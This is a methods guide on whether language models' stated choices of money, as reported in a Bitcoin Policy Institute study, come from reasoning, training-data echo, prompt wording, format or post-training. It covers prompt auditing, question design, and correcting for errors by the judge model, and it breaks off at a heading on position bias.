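# How to tell whether a language model's stated monetary preferences reflect reasoning or its training data

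## The question, the study that raised it, and five possible explanations

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants and AI agents run on such models. Agents carry out tasks with little supervision and may come to hold and spend money. When someone asks a model which money it would use, it picks one and gives reasons. Some researchers collect these answers and report them as the preferences of AI agents. But an answer worked out from the properties of dollars, gold or Bitcoin can read exactly like one repeated from what many people have written about them. Both can also read like an answer that the question itself suggested.

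The dispute about money began in March 2026 with *Which money do AI agents prefer?* by the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a nonprofit that researches policy on Bitcoin and other new monetary networks. Its press release, *Study* (2026), lists six developers whose models were included: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, MiniMax, OpenAI and xAI. However, one passage on the study's website gives the number as five.

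The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* describes a study in which 36 models each answered 28 scenarios, seven for each of four roles of money. The questions offered no list of options. The models replied in free text, and another language model sorted the replies into categories. Each model answered every scenario nine times, at three settings of randomness with three random seeds each, giving 252 answers per model and 9,072 in all.

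A store of value keeps its purchasing power over time. A medium of exchange passes from buyer to seller in everyday payments. A unit of account is the measure in which people quote prices and keep books. Settlement is the final transfer that discharges an obligation. A person may use different instruments for these four roles, for example by saving in gold, paying by bank card and keeping accounts in euros. In a typical savings scenario from the study, the model has 100,000 units of value and must say how it would preserve their purchasing power for five years.

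The instruments that matter most are Bitcoin, a digital currency with a fixed maximum supply and no issuer; stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed price against a currency, usually the US dollar; and fiat money, which a state issues and which includes bank deposits. The shares of answers were as follows, with 2,268 answers in each role.

| Instrument chosen | Store of value | Unit of account | Medium of exchange | Settlement | All answers |
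|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79.1% | 47.0% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 48.3% |
| Stablecoins | 6.7% | 29.5% | 53.2% | 43.4% | 33.2% |
| Fiat and bank money | 6.0% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Tokenised assets, such as gold | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Units of energy or computing | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Unclassified | 2.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 3.4% |

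(The study's commentary gives 4.2% for other cryptocurrencies in the savings scenarios. Its own count, 35 answers of 2,268, comes to 1.5%.)

The headline figure of 48.3% is an average over four equal blocks of questions, so it depends on the choice of blocks. Without the savings scenarios, stablecoins lead Bitcoin by 42.0% to 38.0%. The second headline figure, that 90.8% of classifiable answers chose "digitally-native" money over fiat, depends on how stablecoins are classified. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* pointed out that the data look very different if stablecoins are treated as an extension of the traditional financial system. Applying that change to BPI's counts lowers the digital share to 56.4%.

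The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) explains its result in two different ways. It suggests in its findings that more capable models converge on Bitcoin "when reasoning from first principles about money". But it writes in its limitations section that the results, which come from the same 9,072 answers, "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations", which treats the answers as a reflection of text that people wrote. The percentages don't show which explanation is correct.

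### How a model comes to produce an answer

A language model is first pretrained on a body of text called the training corpus, where it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This text includes what people have written about Bitcoin. Post-training then tunes the model to act as an assistant. Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. They then use preference optimisation, in which it learns which of two answers is better, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model's answer also depends on the prompt, which includes the question and any standing instructions (the system prompt) about the role the model should play.

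*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows all of these in models' answers about consumer brands. Language models name Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then to pick. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories, even though the change in the question was small.

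A language model can favour particular products before any tuning. One pretrained model, given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, while "A well-known web browser is" led to Chrome in 10. Post-training can then change what a model favours. When asked to choose a sauce, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The stage-by-stage evidence comes from three models with closely related training recipes, so it shows one way a preference can form but not how common it is.

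At the moment of answering, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the rule as

P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ)

where x is the prompt, u_i(x) is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If the tokens A and B stand for two options, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds) is (u_A − u_B)/τ. A gap of one point gives A odds of about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, and about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice but never changes which option leads. Economists will recognise the random utility model, in which a chooser ranks options by a fixed value plus a random shock. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two rules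 are equivalent.

Bitcoin's share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7% at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute concludes that the preferences are embedded in the models' weights rather than produced by sampling. The finding does count against sampling noise. But temperature affects only how a model picks a token from scores it has already computed, and the same system prompt preceded every question at all three settings. The share would have been just as stable whether those scores came from reasoning, the training corpus or the prompt's wording. Free-text answers complicate this further because the model draws one token at a time, and each draw depends on what it has already written, including its reasons.

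### What "preference" can mean for a model

The word "preference" has a weak sense and a strong one. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, uses the weak sense, to mean a relative tendency to choose an option under a given frame and a given set of options, without claiming that the model has a stable utility function. The frame is the role, purpose and criteria that a prompt sets for the choice. BPI found a preference in this weak sense, since the models it tested tended to choose Bitcoin in savings scenarios under its prompt.

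In the strong sense, a preference is part of a stable ordering. In choice theory, an ordering must be complete and transitive. It is complete if any two options can be compared (indifference counts), and transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers test a probabilistic version of transitivity. If p_ij is the probability that the model picks i over j, strong stochastic transitivity requires that whenever p_ij and p_jk are both at least one half, p_ik is at least as large as the larger of the two.

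In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairwise choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They presented each pair in both orders, with four wordings and randomised labels. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the inconsistencies in the models' choices were larger than any single ordering with random noise could produce. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, a model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

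Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it held several orderings at once and used one of them for each answer. They find this plausible because the corpus comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and post-training pools the judgments of many raters. They don't claim that the model actually holds several orderings, and a single ordering was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers on the moral dilemmas. If a model picks Bitcoin in five of nine runs of the same financial scenario, we can't tell from that percentage alone whether it is close to indifferent or alternates between one firm ranking with Bitcoin on top and another with Treasury bills on top.

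Models' choices can also look much more orderly. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models menus of assets described only by expected return and standard deviation, and required a one-token answer. The models rejected plainly inferior assets, ranked the rest consistently, and were all averse to risk. Yet moving an asset within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. Comparing options on two numbers is easy. Money has many more properties, and people disagree about which ones are desirable, so it is probably unsafe to assume that models' choices of money will be as orderly.

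A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when nothing depends on the answer, whereas an observer infers a revealed preference from choices the model actually made. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring revealed preferences by requiring 20 models to perform the tasks they had chosen. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release for its own study also refers to the models' "revealed preferences". *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, a financial newsletter from Blockworks, disputes that label because the study recorded only what models say. Blockworks is right, since no model in the study held, paid or lost anything. In a later follow-up, the Institute notes that it did not observe agents spending or saving actual money.

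### Five explanations of the same answer

Suppose a model says it would keep its savings in Bitcoin. The explanation most favourable to BPI is that the model reached this answer by reasoning. It would have identified what a five-year reserve requires, considered how each instrument's supply, issuer, volatility and ease of sale meet those requirements, and chosen the best match. The strongest support for this explanation is that the models chose differently for saving and for payments. If they simply favoured Bitcoin for everything, they would have favoured it for payments too, but there they preferred stablecoins. The reasons they gave for Bitcoin (fixed supply, self-custody, no dependence on an institution) are also at least relevant to saving. But training data in which people recommend Bitcoin for saving and stablecoins for paying would produce the same choices and the same reasons.

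The echo explanation is that the answer repeats what the training corpus says about a named thing and would be the same whatever the case at hand. The Blockworks newsletter argues that people have spent a decade filling the internet with explanations of how crypto provides censorship resistance and long-term value, so it is no surprise that models repeat the recommendation with conviction. BPI stresses that no prompt mentioned Bitcoin. This is a fair defence against one kind of leading question, but it does little to rule out echo. When a prompt lists no options, the model has to recall candidates from its training, and it is more likely to recall the names that people mention most often in such contexts.

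Research on other products gives the echo explanation some support. *PriceBench* (2026) estimates how models choose hotels when price and measured signs of quality are held fixed. Of 23 models, 11 preferred all five large chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel, and 7 still did after the researchers controlled for neighbourhood. The study also acknowledges that behaviour alone cannot show whether this is a preference or an association absorbed in pretraining. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in investment analysis, most of the models tested leaned towards large companies and contrarian strategies, and that models often kept their first judgment when given counter-evidence. We would expect this if their answers did not depend on the facts supplied.

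A third possibility is that the prompt supplies the answer. BPI cast each model as an autonomous agent and gave it criteria that included censorship resistance, and Blockworks suspects that this wording steered the models' answers. A model may then reason well towards a conclusion that the criteria had already settled. BPI acknowledges this possibility by listing the framing of its system prompt among the study's limitations. Wu found that Bitcoin's place in a ranking of eight instruments depended heavily on the framing, which is direct evidence for this explanation from the same subject.

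The format of the answer can have a similar effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) analyzes choices between short-term and long-term options in 30 models. It treats a choice that flips when the options swap places or change labels as a response to surface form rather than a preference. Several model families flipped often when the decision concerned a horizon of one to five years, where the better option was presumably less obvious than at the extremes. BPI's open-ended questions rule out this position bias because they don't list options, but their format can still affect the result. When a scenario asks for a single preferred instrument, a model that would have spread its savings appears to favor only its largest holding.

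Finally, post-training may have instilled the answer, even if nobody intended it to. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used in one model's preference optimisation. The better answer named the brand that models now favour in only three requests for a recommendation, so examples recommending the brand did not cause the shift in preference. Parikh suspects the models that judged which answers were better, but says the cause is not known. Post-training might similarly give a model a leaning towards independent or unconventional options, which it then applies to money, although no one has shown this for Bitcoin. Bitcoin's share differs widely between developers, which is compatible with this explanation but also with differences in the corpus.

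### What each explanation predicts

All five explanations predict the same answer to BPI's question as BPI asked it. A researcher can tell them apart by making five kinds of changes, because each explanation predicts a different set of results across the five.

| Source of the answer | Name removed, properties kept | Properties swapped between two names | Wording changed, decision the same | Relevant facts changed | Options reordered |
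|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out from properties | Same choice | Choice follows the properties | Same choice | Choice changes when the facts favour another option | Same choice |
| Echo of discourse | Pull weakens, unless the description gives the name away | Choice stays with the name | Same choice, unless familiar catchwords come or go | Choice stays, even against the facts | Same choice |
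| Supplied by the prompt | Choice goes to whatever fits the prompt's criteria | Choice follows the properties the prompt singles out | Choice changes with the role or the cue words | Choice changes only where the facts touch those criteria | Same choice |
| Produced by the format | Same position or label wins | Little effect | Choice changes if the new wording alters the format | Little effect | Choice moves with the position |
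| Instilled by post-training | Stays if the leaning is general, weakens if it concerns a name | Follows the properties or the name, accordingly | Mostly the same choice | Changes if the leaning is general, may stay if it concerns a name | Same choice |

The first two columns correspond to conditions in Wu's experiment. Each of the eight instruments has an attribute profile, a list of properties such as legal tender or fixed supply. Wu tests every combination of real or anonymous names with true or swapped profiles. In the swapped version, Bitcoin and the US Treasury bill exchange profiles. Wu also adds a condition in which an invented name, "Bitstone", has Bitcoin's profile.

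Some cells in the table are less decisive than they look. Removing the name "Bitcoin" from a description that still mentions a fixed supply and no central issuer may not remove the association, because few other instruments fit that description. Reasoning and prompt supply also predict the same results in much of the table. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the wording while keeping the decision constant. This is difficult because replacing "autonomous agent" with "adviser to a household", for example, changes the tone and arguably also what a good answer would be. Post-training is the hardest explanation to identify from outside, since it can imitate either a reasoned answer or an echo. Its distinctive sign is a difference between the same model before and after tuning, which the table does not cover and which a researcher can look for only if the developer has released both versions.

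The explanations do not exclude one another, and a simple formula shows how they can combine. Let two options A and B differ in several properties. At temperature 1, one can write the log-odds that a model picks A as

log-odds(A over B) = Σ_k w_k (a_kA − a_kB) + (n_A − n_B) + (s_A − s_B)

where a_kA records whether A has property k, w_k is the weight the model gives that property, n is the pull of each name, and s is the pull of each option's place in the list. An answer worked out from the properties lives in the first sum, echo of a name in the second term, and format in the third. A prompt acts mostly by raising or lowering the weights, and post-training can alter any part of the expression. Swapping the two profiles reverses the sign of the first sum and leaves the names alone, which is why that control is informative. Real models need not add things up so neatly, but the formula makes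 clear that all the terms can be at work in one answer.

A model's stated preference can reflect both reasoning and training data. For example, a fixed money supply protects savers from dilution, but it also prevents any authority from expanding the supply to steady the price. A model can know both facts and apply them correctly to the scenario, yet still have to decide how much each one matters. Buchanan and Foster make the general point that when ends conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, because the trade-off depends on preference and analysis can't settle it. If the importance a model gives to fixed supply reflects how often its training data praises scarcity, then the model is reasoning from values it got from that data. BPI's two statements about its own results could both be true in this way.

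So it is better to test what a model's answer tracks than whether the model reasoned or repeated. An answer tracks a feature of the case if it changes when that feature changes and everything else stays the same. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests this neatly by telling two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which belonged to the same country and exchanged one to one. The researchers also told the models that people treat the two currencies differently. In one study, the only evidence they gave for this was that people had preferred 28 of one currency to 26 of the other, which shows only that people prefer more money. They swapped the names in half the sessions. Because the currencies are equal in value, a preference for the supposedly popular one would track only reported human liking.

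## Wording the question so that it does not supply the answer

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as easily as the facts in it, so researchers should check the wording before running any model. The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes its scenarios as "designed to be neutral, with no suggested currencies or predetermined answers". The prompts it has published suggest no currency, but a prompt can favour a currency without naming it. Anyone can check the published system prompt and savings scenarios for this.

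### Auditing a prompt line by line

The audit starts with a list of the instruments a sensible person might choose. For savings, these would include bank deposits, government bonds, gold, shares, property, stablecoins and Bitcoin. The auditor then goes through the prompt line by line and marks whether each line makes each instrument a better or worse answer, or rules it out. The lines to mark are those that set the model's role, the criteria it should use, the constraints in the scenario, the tone, and the answers it may not give. The auditor should remove any line that favours one instrument unless the research question requires that line.

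People who don't know what result the researcher expects should do the marking. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a similar check for 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Two experts other than the scenario's author reviewed each one for realism, and specialists in AI evaluation looked for phrases that might push a model one way. For crisis scenarios, the team also put the more alarming framing in separate sentences, so that they could run each scenario with and without it and measure the effect.

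The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) used a system prompt that casts the model as an autonomous AI agent in a "digital economy", managing its own computing resources and dealing with other agents. This setting suggests digital instruments, although most dollars are digital too. The model also has to guess important facts, such as whether the agent can open a bank account. In one reply that BPI quotes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that "an agent without legal personhood" runs a risk with banks that it can avoid by holding its own Bitcoin. That inference is fair, but it rests on the role rather than on anything about money. The prompt also doesn't specify the currency of the agent's costs. People keep money in dollars or euros largely because they owe rent and taxes in those currencies, whereas BPI's agent has only "units of value" and no bills. Wu measured the effect of such roles and found that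 nine models ranked Bitcoin about fifth of eight instruments as "reliable money" but close to first for an "autonomous economic agent".

The system prompt then lists eight criteria. Censorship resistance (nobody can block a payment) and programmability (payments can follow automatic rules) are standard arguments for cryptocurrencies. Counterparty risk, the danger that someone who owes you money fails to pay, counts against bank deposits and stablecoins and in favour of Bitcoin. Volatility counts against Bitcoin, but the Bitcoin Policy Institute leaves it out of its summary of the prompt, so the prompt is slightly more balanced than the summary. Reliability, speed, cost and long-term value don't clearly favour any one instrument. The list omits deposit insurance, legal recourse after a fraud and legal tender status, all of which would favour ordinary money.

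In response to this criticism, BPI's president has said that nobody told the models which instrument excels on which criterion. That is true and carries some weight, because the models had to do the matching themselves, and with the same list of criteria they preferred stablecoins for payments. But criteria can suggest an answer without naming it. Someone who asks for the best vehicle, judged on towing capacity and ground clearance, will be told about pickup trucks without having mentioned them. Blockworks calls terms that suggest cryptocurrency in this way "crypto-coded", and the president's reply doesn't answer that objection.

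Some of the quoted replies repeat the prompt's criteria. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, listed censorship resistance and the absence of counterparty risk as advantages of Bitcoin. The Bitcoin Policy Institute selected these quotations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. A researcher with all the replies could count how often each criterion appears among the reasons, then remove it from the prompt and count again in the new replies.

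Under the instructions on tone, the models must state a preference clearly, are "not required to be neutral", and may not add disclaimers about being an AI. These rules have a practical purpose, because heavily hedged replies are hard to classify, but they also discourage some honest answers, such as that two instruments are about equally good or that an AI system shouldn't hold money without its operator's approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke character or refused anyway. The judge could not classify 93 of its 252 replies, and these made up three in ten of all unclassified replies in the study.

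### The seven savings scenarios

| Scenario | What the wording asks for | Effect on the possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term reserve | Purchasing power kept for five years | Counts against idle cash, otherwise open |
| Inflation protection | Protection from the erosion of purchasing power | Makes inflation the main danger, so favours gold, shares, inflation-linked bonds or Bitcoin |
| Savings without intermediaries | Least dependence on any single third party, institution or platform | Counts heavily against deposits and stablecoins |
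| Shared treasury | Daily liquidity and long-term value | Open, though a mixture would serve best |
| Transfer to a successor | Survival for 10 to 20 years without management or reliance on any one institution | Counts heavily against deposits and stablecoins |
| Emergency reserve | Stable value and quick conversion | Favours deposits, cash and stablecoins over Bitcoin |
| Several countries | No tie to any single country's monetary policy or banking system | Counts against dollars, Treasury bills and dollar stablecoins |

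Three of the seven scenarios turn common arguments for Bitcoin into requirements: savings without intermediaries, transfer to a successor, and savings across several countries. Researchers can legitimately ask what would suit a saver who wants independence from institutions, but they would then find that models recommend Bitcoin to such savers, which is much less surprising. Four of the scenarios also require a single instrument.

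These requirements can't explain the whole result, though. Each scenario produced 324 answers, and 1,794 of the answers across all seven scenarios were Bitcoin. Even if all 972 answers in the three slanted scenarios were Bitcoin, the other four must have produced at least 822 Bitcoin answers, or 63.4% of their 1,296. Bitcoin therefore led even where the scenario didn't ask for independence from institutions or countries. The calculation doesn't rule out an effect from the system prompt, however, since the same one preceded all seven scenarios.

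The Bitcoin Policy Institute said it would test other framings in future work. Its follow-up with 13 newer models kept the original questions and system prompt, so the similar result for savings (70.8% Bitcoin) can't show whether the wording influenced the answers. On questions about setting prices and keeping accounts, however, the newer models chose fiat money in 46.9% of answers, up from 15.7%, and fiat overtook Bitcoin, so the prompt doesn't determine every model's answer.

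### Rewriting one scenario

In the scenario about several countries, an AI agent has earned 75,000 units of value and wants to store them in a form not tied to any one country. A more neutral version could read:

> An organisation works in four countries and pays its costs in the four local currencies. It has saved the equivalent of one year's costs and does not expect to need the money for three years. How should it hold these savings? You may name one instrument, or several with rough shares. If the choice depends on something not stated here, say what. If you see no good reason to prefer one option, say so. Explain your answer.

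BPI's question specifies a property the answer must have. The rewritten question describes circumstances in which someone might want that property and leaves the model to decide whether it matters. A basket of the four currencies, which would match the savings to the costs, is now an obvious candidate alongside gold, government bonds and Bitcoin.

The new scenario also needs a new system prompt, or none at all. The researcher can ask the model to name its own criteria before it chooses. Alternatively, the researcher can draw a few criteria at random for each run, from a long list that includes both deposit insurance and censorship resistance, and measure the effect of each. If the study is about AI agents, the saver can be software, but the prompt should then state what the software can access, such as a bank account and a digital wallet that its operator has opened.

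No wording is completely neutral. Mentioning four local currencies makes currencies more prominent, and a three-year horizon favours less volatile assets more than a twenty-year horizon would. But these assumptions are at least visible, and another researcher can change them one at a time.

### Open-ended questions and lists of options

As BPI argues, its open-ended questions eliminate anchoring, the pull of whatever options a questioner offers. But the result then depends on what the model recalls and how someone later sorts the replies. If the model instead sees every candidate in a list, the result depends on who wrote the list. Jensen and colleagues preferred fixed options because these let them change one variable at a time, compare repeated runs directly and score about 380,000 responses without coding them by hand.

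Researchers disagree about how a question's format changes a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the evidence. In one study, models' survey answers became more random after researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. In another, models showed stronger cultural leanings when the questions had no fixed options, while a third found models fairly consistent with and without them. It therefore makes sense to ask about money in both formats and to be suspicious of a preference that appears in only one.

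Wu's list is a useful starting point. It contains dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, an S&P 500 index fund and residential property. It omits stablecoins, which were the most common answer to BPI's payment questions. The list would suit a study of savings better than one of payments.

The number of options a list includes for each type of money also affects the result. Suppose a model gives "dollars" and "Bitcoin" equal scores and so picks each half the time. If the researcher replaces "dollars" with cash, deposits and Treasury bills, each with the same score as before, the exponential rule for turning scores into probabilities cuts Bitcoin's share to a quarter, even though Bitcoin's score hasn't changed. Rankings have a similar problem. Wu's models placed Bitcoin fifth of eight as reliable money, behind three dollar instruments and gold. If the dollar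 instruments were merged into one, Bitcoin would be third of six.

A researcher can build a balanced list by combining the answers from an open-ended pilot with the instruments that people in the same position hold. The entries should have descriptions of similar length and tone. At least two entries should share each property that might lead a model to choose an entry, as gold and Bitcoin share scarcity. The researcher should also decide how to group the entries before seeing any results.

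A list of answers usually also needs a way to decline. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined an earlier study that had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings did not replicate once the model could say it was indifferent. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias, where adding "Skip" to "Yes" and "No" rarely shifted preferences by more than five percentage points. This may be because "Skip" lets the model decline the question rather than answer that it is indifferent.

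The exact wording of the options can matter too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5, an old model, arithmetic problems in which the last of five options was always correct. The model's accuracy was 32.3% when that option read "None of the above" but 16.7% when it read "Something else". A question about money should list "equally good", "depends on information not given", "none of these" and "I would rather not answer" separately, because they are four different results. A sample question in *Think Again!* (2025) similarly offers both "Unsure" and "No opinion".

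A researcher should allow "none" and "it depends" whenever a real decision-maker could refuse, wait or split the money, as in most savings decisions. Open-ended questions should also state that such answers are allowed, because in informal tests for *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o tended to take a side unless the prompt explicitly offered neutrality. The main reason to leave these options out is to measure a slight preference between two instruments, since a model might otherwise call every close case a tie. It is then worth rerunning a sample with the option restored. When Jensen and colleagues did this with "None of the above", models chose it in a sizeable minority of reruns, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

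### How the judge's categories shape the headline

The judge model that sorted BPI's replies was Claude Haiku 4.5. It read each full reply and returned a category, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence summary of the reasoning. Most of its instructions are sensible. For example, a reply that considers Bitcoin but rejects it for stablecoins counts as stablecoins. If a reply splits the money, the largest share determines the category, so a portfolio with 40% in Bitcoin and 30% each in bonds and dollars counts the same as one entirely in Bitcoin.

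The treatment of physical and financial assets is harder to defend. BPI told the judge to count any gold, stocks, bonds or property as tokenised, meaning that a digital token represents the asset. Its reason was that an AI agent can't hold tangible things. The same argument applies to dollars, since an agent can't hold banknotes either, but BPI left bank money in the fiat category. Under this rule, a model that recommended gold in a vault would count as choosing "digitally-native" money. A model that recommended Treasury bills, as GPT-5 Mini did in one quoted reply, might be counted the same way, even though a Treasury bill is a promise by the US government to pay dollars.

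Stablecoins also count as digitally native, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute discloses in its press release. Besides the 56.4% that remains without them, the counts published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute allow several other groupings:

| What counts towards the share | Answers | Share of the 8,768 classified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except fiat and bank money (BPI's figure) | 7,959 | 90.8% |
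| The same, without gold, stocks, bonds and property | 7,860 | 89.6% |
| The same as BPI's figure, without stablecoins | 4,946 | 56.4% |
| Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, without stablecoins | 4,761 | 54.3% |
| Bitcoin alone | 4,378 | 49.9% |
| Fiat money and stablecoins together | 3,822 | 43.6% |

The odd rule about tokenised assets changes the headline figure by only about one point, because few models chose such assets, but the decision about stablecoins changes it by 34 points. BPI's 90.8% fairly measures how often models chose something other than fiat or bank money. It is misleading as evidence that they rejected the dollar, because the stablecoins BPI gives as examples (USDC, USDT and DAI) all aim to be worth one dollar. The press release also refers to over 90% "of responses", but the figure is 87.7% when the 304 unclassified replies are included.

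The grouping also affects the results for individual models. BPI reports that 22 of the 36 models put Bitcoin first and none put fiat first. If fiat and stablecoins were one category, at least four of those 22 would put the combined category ahead of Bitcoin: Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax's M1, M2.1 and M2.5. For GPT-5.2, the combined category would reach 76.6%, compared with 18.3% for Bitcoin.

### Checking the judge and correcting for its errors

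A judge can also misread replies. To find out how often, a researcher draws a random sample of replies and has two people label them without seeing the judge's labels, with a rule agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. The sample gives two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true Bitcoin answers that the judge labels as Bitcoin. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. If the true share of Bitcoin answers is θ, the judge will on average report

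p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where the first term is the Bitcoin answers it catches and the second is the other answers it mistakes for Bitcoin. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models and notes that it fails when q₀ + q₁ = 1, which means the judge is equally likely to label a reply "Bitcoin" whatever the reply contains.

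BPI's published methodology doesn't include a comparison with hand labels, so the judge's error rates here are assumptions. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, the reported 48.3% becomes (0.483 + 0.97 − 1)/0.92, or 49.2%. The same correction raises Bitcoin's share of savings answers from 79.1% to 82.7% and lowers its share of settlement answers from 30.9% to 30.3%. The two types of error cancel out at 37.5%, so the correction raises shares above that level and lowers shares below it.

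The hand labels add their own uncertainty, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes it. The variance formula behind that interval, applied to 100 hand-labelled Bitcoin answers and 100 others, gives a margin of about three points on either side of the 49.2%. Most of that margin comes from the 200 labels and very little from the 9,072 replies. The margin is too narrow because the formula treats the replies as independent, although each model answered every scenario nine times. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each type first, then putting the remaining effort into the type that contributes more to the uncertainty.

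Comparisons between models need more care because a judge may mark some models' answers more accurately than others'. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark two models' answers to mathematics questions. The two models differed by 0.3 percentage points in true accuracy, but one judge's raw marks favored the less accurate model by 4.6 points. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model. For BPI, differences in these error rates matter little when comparing Anthropic's average of 68% Bitcoin with OpenAI's 26%, since only a very poor judge could produce such a gap. They could easily matter when comparing Claude Sonnet 4 (89.7%) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (88.5%).

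Work on language models as annotators suggests that these errors often affect conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger et al., 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing, and it was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. Identifying which money a reply recommends is probably among the easier tasks, and BPI's main differences are large, so a check would probably confirm its broad results, though it may not confirm small differences between models.

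In this example, correcting the judge's misreadings changes the headline share for Bitcoin by about one point, while reclassifying stablecoins changes the share for digital money by 34 points. The category rules deserve at least as much attention as the judge's accuracy. Readers can use BPI's counts to reclassify stablecoins, but they can't separate Treasury bills from gold, because the judge put both in the same category. It is safer to have the judge record the exact instrument each reply names, and to group the instruments afterwards.

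## Running multiple choice and removing the effects of the format

In a forced choice, the model must pick one listed option, so researchers don't need a judge model to sort the replies. They can also measure how strongly the model leans towards an option. But the letters labelling the options, their order and the other options in the list can all change the result. Researchers can measure each of these effects and remove some of them.

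### From letters to a measured preference

Suppose a question offers Bitcoin as option A and a US Treasury bill as option B, and ends with "I choose option". If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can run it and inspect its internal numbers, the researcher only needs to run it once to read the scores for A and B and convert them to probabilities. Several tokens can stand for the same letter (a capital, a lower-case letter, a letter with a space before it), so Buchanan and Foster add the probabilities of those tokens.

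The model also gives some probability to outputs other than the listed letters. Researchers usually rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. This hides how much probability the model put elsewhere. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the listed letters.

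These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so the researcher has to ask each question many times and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each question 20 to 50 times. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 11 percentage points if the true share is 50%. The temperature should be 1, because at 0 the model nearly always gives the most likely letter, and a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% one. In an example that *GYROval* cites, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected result of a true-or-false test from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled its variance.

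In the random utility model, which is equivalent to the exponential rule (the softmax) that turns scores into probabilities, each option i has a realised value

U_i = u_i + τε_i

where u_i is the model's score for the option's letter, τ is the temperature and ε_i is a random shock from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed to the right. The option with the highest realised value wins. At temperature 1, a log-odds gap of 0 between A and B means no preference, a gap of 1 gives A 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

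Economists who study people see only their choices and have to infer the fixed values behind them. The main advantage of the method is that they can read an open-weight model's scores directly. But the equivalence is purely mathematical, so it holds for any scores, even if a model gives the letter A the highest score whichever asset it labels. It provides a scale for measuring preferences but no evidence that a model has any. To find that evidence, researchers have to test whether the scores depend on the assets or the format.

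### Position bias and mirrored presentation

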